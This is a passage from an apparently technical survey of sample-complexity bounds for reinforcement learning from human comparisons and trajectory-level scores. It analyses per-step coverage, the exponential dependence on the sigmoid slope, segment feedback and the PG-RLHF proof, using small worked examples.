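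(E_π[f(τ)])² ≤ (1 + H(C − 1)) · E_μ[f(τ)²] ≤ H · C · E_μ[f(τ)²].

For ten steps and C = 2, the first factor is 11, while the whole-trajectory coefficient is 1,024. In the two-step example with independent actions, the factor is 3, and some choices of f reach it exactly.

The same calculation bounds the preference coverage coefficient. If μ produces both trajectories of each pair independently and also serves as the reference, then for any class of per-step rewards

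C_pref² ≤ H(C − 1)/2.

FREEHAND therefore needs only per-step coverage of one target policy in this case. For the fair-coin data, the bound is H/2, the value found earlier for a single unknown reward per fast step. It still holds if the reward for going fast differs from step to step. With ten steps, returns between 0 and 2, a million reward models, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula in the previous section gives 2.4 million comparisons. If the class allowed arbitrary rewards on whole trajectories, the formula would give 244 million.

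### From total rewards to comparisons

Theorem 4 of Jia and colleagues extends their result to human comparisons. One Markov policy π_ref produces both trajectories of every pair independently, people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward is a sum of per-step rewards in a class 𝓡. All returns lie between 0 and V_max. For the maximum likelihood estimate r̂, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average absolute error in the predicted return difference between a trajectory of π and one of π′ is at most

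c · H^{3/2} · V_max · e^{2V_max} · √( max(C(π), C(π′)) · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n ).

The printed statement has the number of policies inside the logarithm, but the proof uses the number of reward models.

To prove the theorem, Jia and colleagues treat a pair as one trajectory of 2H steps. The first H steps follow π, the environment then returns to its starting state, and the last H steps follow π′. Reversing the sign of f in the second half makes the total equal to the error in the return difference, and the change-of-measure lemma applies to the long trajectory. The combined data policy is still Markov even if the two halves use different policies, so the argument also works when people always compare a recording from one Markov policy with one from another.

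The factor V_max · e^{2V_max} replaces the slope constant in FREEHAND's guarantee but is looser. For V_max = 2, the factor is 109, while the slope constant is 9.5.

Setting π = π⋆ and π′ = π̂ in Theorem 4 gives a bound on the policy error. Without pessimism, the bound includes the coverage of the learned policy π̂. Because π̂ is unknown before training, a guarantee made at that point requires all-policy coverage. For total rewards, Jia and colleagues modify ARMOR, an existing pessimistic algorithm that chooses its policy much as FREEHAND does when the transitions are unknown. Their bound for the modified algorithm contains only the per-step coefficient of π⋆.

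*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a guarantee for comparisons that also depends only on the per-step coefficient of π⋆. Its algorithm, OPAC, alternates between improving the policy and finding a reward and value function that fit the data but are unfavourable to that policy. The proof uses the improved lemma and again assumes that one Markov policy collected the data. It also assumes that the class of value functions can represent the results of the algorithm's updates.

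### Why the theorems do not conflict

In the environments behind Theorem 2, the last two actions of every recording depend on each other even though the state is the same. No Markov policy can produce such data. A Markov policy that took the unusual action equally often at each of the two steps would sometimes take it at both and sometimes at neither, which would produce the missing trajectories. Comparisons involving those trajectories would distinguish the two rewards. Theorem 2 allows any distribution of recorded trajectories, while the results of Jia and colleagues hold only for a Markov data policy.

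Zhan and colleagues suggest that per-step coverage might be sufficient under an additional assumption, for instance about the structure of the reward. But Theorem 2 already assumes per-step rewards, so a further assumption is needed about how the data were generated.

Markov data are not enough if the return is an arbitrary function of the trajectory. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* proves this for tasks in which a trajectory earns 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. The transitions are deterministic and the best policy has a per-step coefficient of at most 2, but with n recorded outcomes every learner has an expected loss of at least

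(1 − n · 2^{1−H})/4

on some task. Getting the loss down to 1/8 takes at least 2^{H−2} recordings, or 262,144 for 20 steps.

Data can cover every single step and still not be enough to learn the reward. Consider a combination lock with H binary digits. If a fair coin picks each digit, every correct digit appears in about half the recordings. But all the recordings fail unless one happens to have the full combination, and a failure reveals almost nothing about any single digit. Human comparisons of n pairs would not help either, since they can't reveal more than the 2n outcomes themselves.

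| Recorded trajectories | Return | Is per-step coverage enough? |
|---|---|---|
| From one Markov policy | Sum of per-step rewards | Yes, up to factors polynomial in H |
| With correlated actions | Sum of per-step rewards | No, the error can remain for every n |
| From one Markov policy | Any function of the trajectory | No, some tasks need about 2ᴴ recordings |

Including the full history in the state makes any recorded behaviour Markov, which satisfies the assumption of Jia and colleagues. But it makes per-step coverage much harder, because the data must then include each of the target's actions after the same history, as with language models.

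### Data pooled from several policies

A dataset that combines recordings from several Markov policies, such as successive versions of the same system, may not itself be Markov. In the two-step example, one deterministic policy could supply all the (a₁, b₁) recordings and another all the (a₂, b₂) recordings. The pooled recordings would have a per-step coefficient of 2 for the target but contain no information about which of the two rewards is correct.

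Some randomness in each policy makes learning possible, but it may still take many comparisons. Suppose the first policy usually takes a₁ and b₁, the second usually takes a₂ and b₂, and each switches to the other action independently at each step with the same probability. People compare random pairs from the pool, which contains equal numbers of recordings from both policies and also serves as the reference.

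| Chance of switching at each step | Per-step coefficient | Whole-trajectory coefficient | C_pref² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 2 | 101 | 25 |
| 0 | 2 | infinite | infinite |

The number of comparisons in FREEHAND's guarantee is proportional to the last column. That number is therefore multiplied by 25 when the chance of switching falls from 50% to 1%, even though the pooled per-step coefficient stays the same.

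Pooling does little harm if one contributing policy covers the target by itself. Suppose a Markov policy supplies a share w of the recordings and has per-step coefficient C for the target. The variance of the reward error over the whole pool is at least w times its variance over that policy's recordings, so C_pref² is at most H(C − 1)/(2w) with that policy as the reference. If 10% of the recordings in the two-step example came from independent coin flips and the rest from the two deterministic policies, C_pref² would be 10 instead of infinite. Developers who know which policy made each recording should compute the per-step coefficient separately for each policy, because the pooled coefficient can look good even when none of the individual ones do.

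Filtering can create the same correlations. Suppose a robot performs a two-step task, and a coin flip decides whether each step is fast or slow. If engineers keep only the recordings with exactly one fast step, the first action determines the second. A human operator can have a similar effect by acting on memories of earlier choices that the state does not record.

For linear rewards, developers can detect the problem from the comparison covariance matrix, without knowing how the data arose. In the two-step example, let the four features count the uses of a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂. Every comparison of two different recordings has the feature difference (1, −1, 1, −1) or its negative. The target's features minus those of (a₁, b₁) are (0, 0, −1, 1), which is not a multiple of that vector, so the comparisons cannot determine how much higher the target's reward is than that of (a₁, b₁). If the two actions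 are chosen independently, some pairs of recordings differ by exactly (0, 0, −1, 1).

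## What longer trajectories cost

Jia and colleagues showed that per-step coverage is enough up to factors polynomial in the horizon H, but these factors can be large. If the data must grow as H⁴, doubling H requires 16 times as many trajectories. Longer trajectories also have a wider range of returns, so more comparisons fall where the sigmoid is flat, which can multiply the data needed by a factor exponential in H. Numerical scores don't involve the sigmoid, so results about them show how much more data is needed when a single total replaces a reward at every step.

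### One score per trajectory

In the main setting of *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, each step has a reward between 0 and 1, and the learner sees one score for each recorded trajectory. The score lies between 0 and H and equals the trajectory's return on average. The paper's algorithm, OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic), starts with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, then repeats two steps K times.

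1. Evaluate the current policy π. Choose a per-step reward model r and an action-value function f to minimise the sum of three terms: the lead of π over the recorded behaviour according to f, β times the inconsistency between f and r, and β times the squared error of r on the recorded scores.
2. Improve the policy. In every state s, multiply the probability of each action a by exp(f(s, a)/η), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

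The final policy picks one of the K policies at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end.

The function f is consistent with r if the value f gives each action equals the action's reward under r plus the average value of π's next action. Random transitions make the squared gap between the two sides positive even when f is consistent, so OPAC subtracts the smallest squared gap that any function in the class achieves. The lead term makes the estimate pessimistic because, among reward models and value functions that fit the data about equally well, the minimisation favours those that assign π a low value.

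Let C be the per-step coverage coefficient of the best policy. If the classes contain the true reward and can represent the algorithm's updates, and K is at least n, then the policy error is at most of order

H² · √(C/n),

apart from logarithmic factors (Theorem 1). About H⁴C/ε² trajectories are therefore enough for an error of ε.

The proof bounds the errors of the reward model and the value function separately. Scores range up to H, so the mean squared error of the predicted returns is of order H²/n. When the policy changes, the improved change-of-measure lemma multiplies this by HC, and taking the square root gives H^{3/2}√(C/n). The value function's inconsistencies at the H steps add up to order H³/n, which becomes H²√(C/n) after the same multiplication and square root. In this proof, the largest term comes from estimating long-run values rather than from fitting the reward.

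### Where the fourth power comes from

Theorem 2 shows that every algorithm loses at least order H²/√n on some task, even when C is at most 2. The tasks are deterministic chains in which the state is the step number, whatever the learner does. At each step, one of two actions has an average reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other has (1 − Δ)/2. In the data, each action comes from a fair coin flip. There are no transitions to learn and the coverage is good, so the only difficulty is working out the better action at each of the H steps from total scores.

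The proof sets Δ = H/(16√n) and considers at least e^{H/8} possible sequences of best actions, any two of which differ in at least H/8 places. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the data that two such sequences produce is at most H/32 over all n recordings. By Fano's inequality, this is too little information to identify the right sequence reliably, so the learner gets a constant fraction of the steps wrong and loses at least H²/(1024√n). The theorem requires n ≥ 64H², and in that range this lower bound is at most H/8192, so it shows the rate of growth but not how much data a particular task needs.

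The paper compares H⁴/ε² with a known lower bound of order H³/ε² for data with a reward at every step. It attributes the extra factor of H to compressing H rewards into one score. But the H³ bound comes from other tasks, and the scores in the chain are unusually noisy. Each score is either 0 or H, and the probability that it is H equals the return divided by H. A trajectory with a return near H/2 therefore gets a score with a standard deviation of about H/2.

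We can separate the effect of summing from the effect of this noise with a direct calculation. Suppose we want to estimate the gap between the two actions at each step with a standard error of ε/H, so that the errors at all the steps together cause a total loss of about ε.

| What each recording shows | Noise variance | Recordings needed | H = 10, ε = 1 | H = 20, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reward of 0 or 1 at every step | 1/4 per step | H²/ε² | 100 | 400 |
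| The sum of those rewards | H/4 | H³/ε² | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| One score, either 0 or H | H²/4 | H⁴/ε² | 10,000 | 160,000 |

On this chain, summing the rewards contributes one factor of H, and the noisier score contributes another. If the scores had no noise, about H + 1 suitably different trajectories would determine every gap exactly, because each score would be a linear equation in the unknown rewards. So how people or tests produce the score can matter as much as the trajectory's length.

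The upper and lower bounds are also further apart than they seem, because Theorem 1 omits the logarithm of the number of reward models. For the chain this logarithm is at least H/8, so the full upper bound is of order H⁵/ε². If the learner only had to decide between two sequences with opposite actions at every step, on the order of H³/ε² recordings would be enough, because every step would provide evidence about the same decision.

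### When every step must succeed

When the return is not a sum over steps, the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with trajectory length. The combination lock described earlier can take order 2ᴴ recordings to learn despite good per-step coverage. This lower bound assumes that the digits in the recorded attempts are chosen at random. With H = 20, random choices open the lock about once in a million attempts. If the recorded behaviour instead gets each digit right 95% of the time, 36% of attempts succeed, and one success reveals the whole combination. For tasks such as proofs, where one wrong step can spoil the result, the share of successful recordings is therefore a better guide to how much data is needed than per-step coverage.

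The paper defines a reward process coefficient to determine which other scoring rules are learnable. For each pair of candidate reward functions, it sums their mean squared difference over steps and divides by the mean squared difference between their predicted outcomes. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. For locks with fair-coin data, it is H · 2^{H−1}, or about 10 million for 20 digits.

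Theorem 6 gives a polynomial guarantee when this coefficient and a similar one for value estimates are both small and the scoring rule can be calculated backwards from the last step in a suitable way. The theorem doesn't include Theorem 1 as a special case. If the class contains two reward functions that divide the same total differently among the steps, they predict identical outcomes, and the coefficient for ordinary sums is infinite.

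### Learning online from total scores

An online learner doesn't need a dataset that already covers the best policy, but it has to find good behaviour by itself. Bounds for online learners use per-step coverability, C_cov, which is the smallest all-policy coefficient that any data distribution could attain. With S states and A actions, coverability is at most SA, because the data can be spread evenly over all state-action pairs. It depends on the environment and the policies, not on the reward.

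Unlike OPAC, which is pessimistic, the algorithm in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* is optimistic. In each round it chooses the reward model and value function that maximize predicted return minus penalties for inconsistency and for errors on past scores. It then runs H episodes. In episode h, the new policy acts for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy acts for the rest, so the scores from successive switching points help show what each step contributed.

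With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs order C_cov · H³/ε² episodes, times a term for the size of the function classes. On the same scale, OPAC's requirement is order C · H²/ε². When transitions are deterministic, a simpler version needs only a class of value functions, because the reward equals the value of an action minus the best value at the next state. This version runs one episode per round, but its bound has H⁴ instead of H³.

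The learner must choose the reward model and the value function together. Suppose only the second of two actions matters. The first step gives a reward of 0.20, and the second gives 0.20 for a₁ and 0.19 for a₂. A rival reward model assigns 0 to the first step, 0.38 to a₁ and 0.39 to a₂. Both models predict a total of 0.39 for a₂. If the learner has only tried a₂, fits the reward first and picks the rival, it concludes that a₂ is better. It then keeps taking a₂, never finds out that the rival is wrong, and gets 0.01 less in every episode than it would with a₁. If it instead chose the reward model and value function together, optimistically, it would favour the true reward, which fits the same scores and predicts a total of 0.40 for a₁, so it would try a₁.

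Total scores can also be exponentially worse than step rewards in an episode of only two steps. In Theorem 4, the learner chooses a direction a, a vector of length 1 with d entries, from a large set and moves to a state that records the choice. One direction v in the set is the target. The two rewards are

r₁ = (1 + a·v + bonus)/3 and r₂ = (1 − a·v)/3,

where the bonus is 1/3 if a = v and 0 otherwise. With step rewards, each attempt shows roughly how close a is to v, and order d²/ε² episodes are enough. But the terms in a·v cancel in the sum, so the total is 2/3 on average for every direction except v. The learner must then search the directions one by one. The set can contain about 1.5^{d/2} of them, or 640 million for d = 100.

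This gap is exponential in the number of features, not in the horizon. It doesn't contradict the polynomial upper bound, because each direction leads to its own state, so coverability is as large as the number of directions.

### What the sigmoid adds

For comparisons, OPAC replaces the squared error on scores with the negative log-likelihood of the answers. The rest of the algorithm stays the same and uses all 2n trajectories in the n pairs. Answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with the return difference multiplied by γ, which measures how sensitive people are to it. Theorem 3 bounds the policy error by order

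√(1 + 1/α) · [ H² · √(C/n) + √(c·H·C/n) ].

The paper describes this as the same dependence on H as for scores, up to constants of the preference model. But both constants depend on H. In terms of the slope constant κ, the definition of α in the appendix gives

1/α = 2κ(γH)/γ²,

which grows as e^{γH}. The other constant, c, is harmless. It is defined through the variance of the log-likelihood ratio between two reward models, and a short calculation shows that it is at most 14γH/3 + 4.

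The number of comparisons in the theorem is proportional to 1 + 1/α. With γ = 1, this factor is about 300 for five steps, 44,000 for ten and 970 million for twenty. If people instead judge the average reward per step, γ is 1/H and the factor no longer grows exponentially with H, but 1/α is then about 10H².

The theorem still improves on the earlier guarantees in one respect. Its number of comparisons is proportional to κ, rather than to κ² as in the bounds of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhan and colleagues. For a return range of 10, this removes a factor of about 22,000. The improvement comes from bounding the excess log-likelihood loss directly and using the slope only once, to convert this loss into a squared error in return differences.

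The proof could be tighter still. OPAC gives the reward loss and the inconsistency the same weight β, so the slope constant also multiplies the value estimation error, which doesn't depend on human answers. With separate weights, the same argument would leave 1/α only in the term with c.

The preference version of the online algorithm compares a trajectory from each exploratory policy with one from the reference policy. Its stated bound has the same order as the bound for scores, but omits the factor 4e^{2β}/β², where β is people's sensitivity to returns scaled between 0 and 1. If each step's reward stays the same size, β grows with the horizon. The factor is about 30 for β = 1 and about 19 million for β = 10.

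### Labels for shorter segments

One remedy is to ask about shorter stretches of behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides an episode of H steps into m equal segments. A person gives each segment a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the probability of a thumbs up is the sigmoid of the segment's return. Rewards lie between −r_max and r_max.

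Their algorithm fits the rewards by maximum likelihood, adds random noise that is larger in directions with less data, and follows the best policy for the noisy rewards. Its regret is the total value it loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. The upper bound on this regret grows as √K and contains the factor exp(H·r_max/(2m)). When K is large enough, a lower bound that holds for every algorithm has nearly the same exponential factor.

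The number of episodes needed for a given average loss scales with the square of the factor. The figures below use H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, the values in the paper's experiments, and leave out the polynomial factors.

| Segments per episode | Largest segment return | Factor in the regret | Factor in the number of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 5 | 10 | 148 | 22,000 |
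| 10 | 5 | 12 | 148 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Going from five segments to twenty quadruples the labels per episode but reduces the last factor by about 1,800. In simulations with nine states, five actions and 30,000 episodes, Du and colleagues found that regret fell rapidly as the number of segments increased.

They found a very different pattern when the label is the sum of noisy rewards in the segment. For known transitions, their upper bound on regret is of order SA√(HK) and their lower bound is of order √(SAHK). Neither bound depends on the number of segments, m, except through logarithms in the upper bound. More segments give more labels, but each label covers fewer steps. In simulations with three states and five actions, regret was almost flat for small m and fell slightly for large m.

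This conclusion depends on the number of states staying fixed as episodes get longer. The two bounds differ by a factor of √(SA). In a chain with a new state at each step, SA is 2H, so labels at every step can reduce regret by a factor of order √H, consistent with the difference between the first two rows of the earlier chain table.

### Comparing trajectories with similar returns

The exponential lower bound for thumbs-up labels doesn't carry over directly to comparisons. In its proof, good and slightly worse behaviour both earn nearly the largest possible return, so people approve of almost everything. If people compared the two kinds of behaviour, the return difference would be close to zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Comparisons become uninformative when the difference between the two returns is large, regardless of how large each return is.

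Trajectories from a single policy often have similar returns even when the range of possible returns is very wide. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot goes fast or slow at each of H steps, and each fast step earns 1. The difference between two trajectories' returns can be as large as H, but its standard deviation is only √(H/2). In large samples, each comparison is weighted by the slope at its own return difference, so the average slope matters more than the smallest. The following values come from the exact distribution of the difference.

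| Steps | Standard deviation of the return difference | Slope constant for the full range | One over the average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 22,000 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 485 million | 9.1 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 18 |

For long trajectories, the last column grows only as √H. The exponential factor in the theorems therefore comes from the worst case, in which only lopsided pairs carry information about the policy of interest.

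When two trajectories differ greatly in return, comparing them through intermediate trajectories can reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose A's return is 10 higher than B's. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 88,000 direct comparisons. With three other trajectories spaced evenly between A and B, people can compare neighbours that differ by 2.5, and about 910 comparisons in total give the same precision. If the steps stay this size, the number of comparisons grows as the square of the return difference, whereas the number of direct comparisons grows exponentially.

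Nobody knows in advance which trajectories are close in return. An online learner can get around this problem by comparing new behaviour with its own current best and updating that baseline as it improves. *Avoiding exp(Rmax) Scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen, Sun and Zhang, 2025) presents an algorithm for language models that uses exploration to make sample complexity polynomial rather than exponential in the range of rewards.

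### Comparing single actions

People can also compare two actions in the same state, as in the setting that Zhu and colleagues considered for linear rewards. Zhan and colleagues extend it to general function classes. For each step of the task, the data contain n states with two actions each. The probability of preferring action a₁ to a₀ is

σ( Q⋆(s, a₁) − Q⋆(s, a₀) ),

where Q⋆(s, a) is the average return from that step on if the learner takes action a and then acts optimally. The learner fits the advantage of each action, which is its value minus the value of the best action in that state. It then picks the action with the highest estimated advantage. This requires neither a model of the transitions nor a search over policies.

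The slope constant now depends on how much one action can change the return, which may be far less than the range of returns. If going slow reduces the robot's reward by 1 and changes nothing else, the slope constant is 5.1, however long the task is. But if a spill ends a task that would have earned another 100, one action can change the return by about 100, and this method loses its advantage.

The data must cover the states that the best policy visits, and the comparisons in those states must show how the best action ranks against every alternative. An alternative that nobody compares could get a high estimate by mistake, and the algorithm does not use pessimism to rule it out.

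Zhan and colleagues also need a margin assumption, because the learner can easily choose wrongly when two actions are almost equally good. Let g be the gap in Q⋆ between the best action and an alternative. For some constants g₀ and b, they assume that

P(0 < g < t) ≤ (t/g₀)ᵇ for every t > 0,

with states drawn from the best policy's trajectories. A larger b makes near-ties rarer.

To see why this helps, assume that every state has a unique best action, and let e be the error in the estimated gap. The learner prefers the alternative only if e is at least g. For any t, this requires either a gap below t or an error of at least t, so its probability is at most

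(t/g₀)ᵇ + E[e²]/t².

The best choice of t makes this of order (E[e²]/g₀²)^{b/(b+2)}. The mean squared error falls as 1/n, so the probability of a mistake falls as n^{−1/3} for b = 1 and as n^{−1/2} for b = 2. If every gap is at least g₀, the probability falls as 1/n. The policy error is at most the sum of these probabilities over steps and alternatives, multiplied by the range of returns.

People need more knowledge to make these comparisons than to compare finished trajectories. The model assumes that they know how well each action would turn out under optimal behaviour, which is what the learner is trying to discover. Suppose a robot can take a narrow corridor or a wide one. The narrow corridor earns 8 with perfect steering but 3 with the robot's present steering, and the wide one earns 5 either way. Someone who imagines perfect steering prefers the narrow corridor with probability 0.95,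 while someone who expects the robot to keep steering badly prefers the wide one with probability 0.88. The algorithm would treat both people's answers as evidence about Q⋆, although only the first person's answers are based on optimal behaviour.

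## A learner that gathers its own comparisons: trajectory lengths and two covariance matrices

*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) presents PG-RLHF, an algorithm that explores, chooses which trajectories people compare, and refits the reward as it goes. An offline learner, by contrast, can use only the comparisons it receives. PG-RLHF extends PC-PG, an exploration method for known rewards, to rewards that the learner must infer from people's answers.

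After each step, the trajectory ends with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, 90% of trajectories have a second step, 81% have a third, and so on, so the average return equals the usual discounted sum of rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are linear in d known features, and each state-action pair's feature vector has norm at most 1.

### One phase of the algorithm

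PG-RLHF runs in N phases, numbered from 0. Phase n has five steps.

1. Run the current policy πₙ K times and record the state-action pair at which each run stops. Average the outer products of these K feature vectors and add the result to the coverage covariance matrix.
2. Update the coverage distribution ρₙ, which is an equal mixture of the pairs visited by π₀, …, πₙ.
3. Draw M pairs of trajectories. For the first trajectory in each pair, pick a phase i from 1 to n at random, draw a starting state and action from ρᵢ₋₁, and follow πᵢ. For the second, follow a fixed baseline policy from the initial state. (In phase 0, the first trajectory comes from π₀ and also begins at the initial state.)
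4. Ask people to compare each pair, and fit the reward weights by maximum likelihood among vectors of length at most 1.
5. Train the next policy πₙ₊₁ on the fitted reward plus an exploration bonus, starting from states and actions drawn from ρₙ.

After the last phase, the algorithm returns a random choice among π₁, …, π_N.

Step 3 doesn't require a simulator that can start anywhere. The learner can draw a starting point from the coverage distribution by running an earlier policy and stopping it at random. It then switches to πᵢ and shows people only the part after the switch. Du and colleagues chose this scheme because step 5 also starts from the coverage distribution, so people judge the kind of behaviour the optimiser will rely on. The comparisons are one phase behind, because people can't compare trajectories of πₙ₊₁ before it exists.

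Each fit uses only the M answers from its own phase. Reusing answers from earlier phases would save human time, but those answers influenced the later policies, so the pooled comparisons would not be independent and the proof would need a different argument.

### The two matrices

Let φ(s, a) be the feature vector of a state-action pair and φ(τ) the sum over a trajectory. Write W for a limit on trajectory length, which the next subsection derives. The two matrices, with averages in place of samples, are

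Σ_cov = E₀[φ(s, a)φ(s, a)ᵀ] + … + Eₙ[φ(s, a)φ(s, a)ᵀ] + I

and, for n ≥ 1,

Σ_HF = (1/n) · (E₁[xxᵀ] + … + Eₙ[xxᵀ]) + (4W²/n) · I, where x = φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂).

In the first formula, Eᵢ is the average over pairs that πᵢ visits. In the second, it is the average over comparisons of πᵢ with the baseline.

| | Coverage covariance matrix | Comparison covariance matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Built from | Features of single steps | Differences between the summed features of two trajectories |
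| Human answers needed | None | One for each difference |
| Combined over phases by | Adding | Averaging |
| Purpose | Setting exploration bonuses | Bounding the error of the fitted reward |

The bonus for a state-action pair is 1/(1 − γ) if φ(s, a)ᵀ Σ_cov⁻¹ φ(s, a) is at least a threshold β, and zero otherwise. With γ = 0.9 the bonus is 10, which equals the average total reward of a policy that gets the maximum reward at every step. PG-RLHF never computes the comparison matrix, which appears only in the proof, so it explores state-action pairs it has rarely visited rather than those whose reward is still uncertain given people's answers.

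The coffee-carrying robot shows how much the two matrices can differ. Its features are (1, 0) for a fast step and (0, 1) for a slow one, with γ = 0.9. In one case, a fair coin picks each step, both in the learner's past policies and in the baseline. In the other, the robot always alternates, starting with a fast step. The table gives the average squared component along the unit vectors in the directions of (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first component measures the total number of steps, and the second measures the excess of fast steps over slow ones. The matrices here omit the added multiples of I.

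| Behaviour | Single steps, either direction | Comparisons, (1, 1) | Comparisons, (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0.5 | 90 | 10 |
| Alternating | 0.5 | 90 | 0.51 |

After 30 phases, φᵀΣ_cov⁻¹φ is about 0.06 for both actions in both cases, so the bonuses would be nearly the same. But the alternating robot's trajectories contain almost equal numbers of fast and slow steps, so comparing them gives little information about which kind of step is better. Evaluating a policy that always goes fast depends on the difference in reward between fast and slow steps, and the error in that difference can be 4.4 times as large as with coin flips.

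The value of 90 is large because the trajectory lengths are random. If all trajectories had ten steps, the value for coin flips would be 10 along (1, −1) but zero along (1, 1), because adding a constant to every step's reward would change all returns equally. When lengths vary, the constant adds more to the return of a longer trajectory, so people's answers depend on the constant.

Neither matrix bounds the other. Adding up the outer products of all the single steps in a pair of trajectories gives 10 in each direction on average. For the alternating robot, this is much less than 90 and much more than 0.51. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, meet the same obstacle with labels on segments of a trajectory, and point out that it breaks the usual argument for exploration bonuses, which adds up uncertainty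 step by step. Their algorithm for unknown transitions uses the two matrices separately. It draws several random reward estimates, which vary more where labels are scarce, and handles uncertainty about transitions with a bonus based on single steps. Unlike PG-RLHF, both this algorithm and the earlier segment-label algorithm of Du and colleagues explore where the labels leave the reward uncertain.

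### A limit on trajectory length

The fixed-horizon theorems rely on a known limit on the norm of a feature difference. When trajectories stop at random, no such limit exists, but very long trajectories are rare. The probability that a trajectory has more than h steps is γʰ. With γ = 0.9, the mean length is 10 steps, half the trajectories have at most 7, and one in 200 has more than 50.

To find a limit that all trajectories probably respect, divide the permitted failure probability δ by the number of trajectories and call the result δ′. If γʰ ≤ δ′, the chance that any trajectory exceeds h is at most δ, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Solving for h gives

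h = log(1/δ′) / log(1/γ) ≤ log(1/δ′)/(1 − γ).

Du and colleagues use the simpler expression on the right as W. Their experiments had 30 phases of 2,500 comparisons each, or 150,000 trajectories in total, with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.005. For these values, the exact formula gives a cap of 164 steps and the simpler one gives 172.

This cap isn't especially wasteful, although it is about 16 times the mean length. The longest of 150,000 such trajectories typically has about 119 steps, and the extra 45 or so are needed to be 99.5% sure that none exceeds the cap. The full algorithm also runs trajectories that nobody compares, to measure coverage and evaluate policies. Counting all 15.3 million of these for one of the experimental settings raises the exact cap to only 208. The problem is how the proof uses the cap.

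No feature difference is longer than 2W, so no squared difference exceeds 4W². With W = 164 that is about 108,000, while the average squared length for the coin-flipping robot is 100. Du and colleagues also add 4W²/n times the identity to the comparison matrix. Finally, the weights have length at most 1, so the predicted return difference of a pair lies between −2W and 2W. This makes the slope constant

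κ = 2 + e^{2W} + e^{−2W}.

### How many samples each matrix needs

The proof works with expected matrices, while the data give only sample averages. Lemma F.1 bounds the gap. For K independent vectors of length at most ℓ, with probability at least 1 − δ′, the average outer product differs from its expectation, in any direction of length 1, by at most

2ℓ² · log(4d/δ′)/√K.

The proof subtracts its expectation from each outer product and applies the matrix Bernstein inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random matrices with mean zero can be from zero.

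A small error in a matrix can cause a large error in its inverse if the matrix has an eigenvalue near zero. The added multiple of the identity prevents this. If the sampling error is at most half that multiple, xᵀΣ⁻¹x changes by at most a factor of 2 for every vector x.

For the coverage matrix, ℓ = 1 and the added multiple is 1. Errors from the phases add up, so each phase needs about 16(N + 1)² · log²(4dN/δ′) state-action pairs. With N = 30 phases, d = 110 features and the δ′ above, this comes to 11 million pairs per phase, while the experiments used 2,500. Collecting these samples requires a working robot or simulator but no human answers.

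For the comparison matrix, the stated requirement is

M ≥ 16W⁴ · log²(4d/δ′)/(4W²)² = log²(4d/δ′),

which is only 543 comparisons. But this calculation takes W as the largest feature difference when it is 2W, and takes 4W² as the multiple of the identity when it is 4W²/n. Applying the lemma with the correct values gives

M ≥ 16n² · log²(4d/δ′).

In the last of 30 phases, n = 29 and the requirement is 7.3 million comparisons. The cap cancels because the sampling error and the added multiple both grow as W². Both requirements are sufficient but not necessary. Like many earlier bounds, they are loose because they treat every vector as if it were as long as the longest one.

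### The reward-error lemma

Once the sample matrix is close to its expectation, the bound on the fitted weights comes directly from the fixed-data estimate of Zhu and colleagues. Lemma D.9 states that in phase n, with probability at least 1 − δ′,

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖ ≤ εₙ, where εₙ = 8 · √( κ²(d + log(1/δ′))/M + 4W²/n ),

with the norm defined by the sample version of Σ_HF.

Lemma D.10 turns this into an error in predicted value. Let Q be the average return of a policy π from state s and action a, including bonuses. Replacing the true reward by the fitted one changes Q by at most

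2εₙ · E‖φ(τ)‖_{Σ_HF⁻¹},

where τ starts at (s, a) and follows π. The bonuses are the same on both sides and cancel. What remains is the average of φ(τ)·(θ̂ − θ⋆), to which the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality applies, and the factor 2 covers the switch from the sample matrix to the expected one.

The lemma takes the norm of the whole sum φ(τ) instead of adding up the norms of the single steps. For the alternating robot, a trajectory of five fast and five slow steps has a norm of 0.75 in the inverse of the comparison matrix (again without the multiple of I), while the norms of its ten steps add up to 9.9. Comparisons of whole trajectories determine the value of a balanced trajectory well, even though they give little information about either kind of step. Adding up the norms of the steps would lose the information about the balanced trajectory.

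The term 4W²/n in εₙ does not shrink as people give more answers, only as the number of phases grows. Suppose people answered infinitely many questions in every phase. In a direction where the average squared feature difference is 90, the lemma would then limit the error to

8/√(1 + 90n/(4W²)).

Two weight vectors of length at most 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so with W = 164 the lemma adds information only after about 18,000 phases, and in a direction with a value of 10 only after about 160,000. The weakness is in the proof rather than the fit, since the maximum likelihood step doesn't use the extra multiple of the identity. Zhu and colleagues allow any positive multiple, but the later part of the PG-RLHF proof, which adds up uncertainty over the phases, needs a large one.

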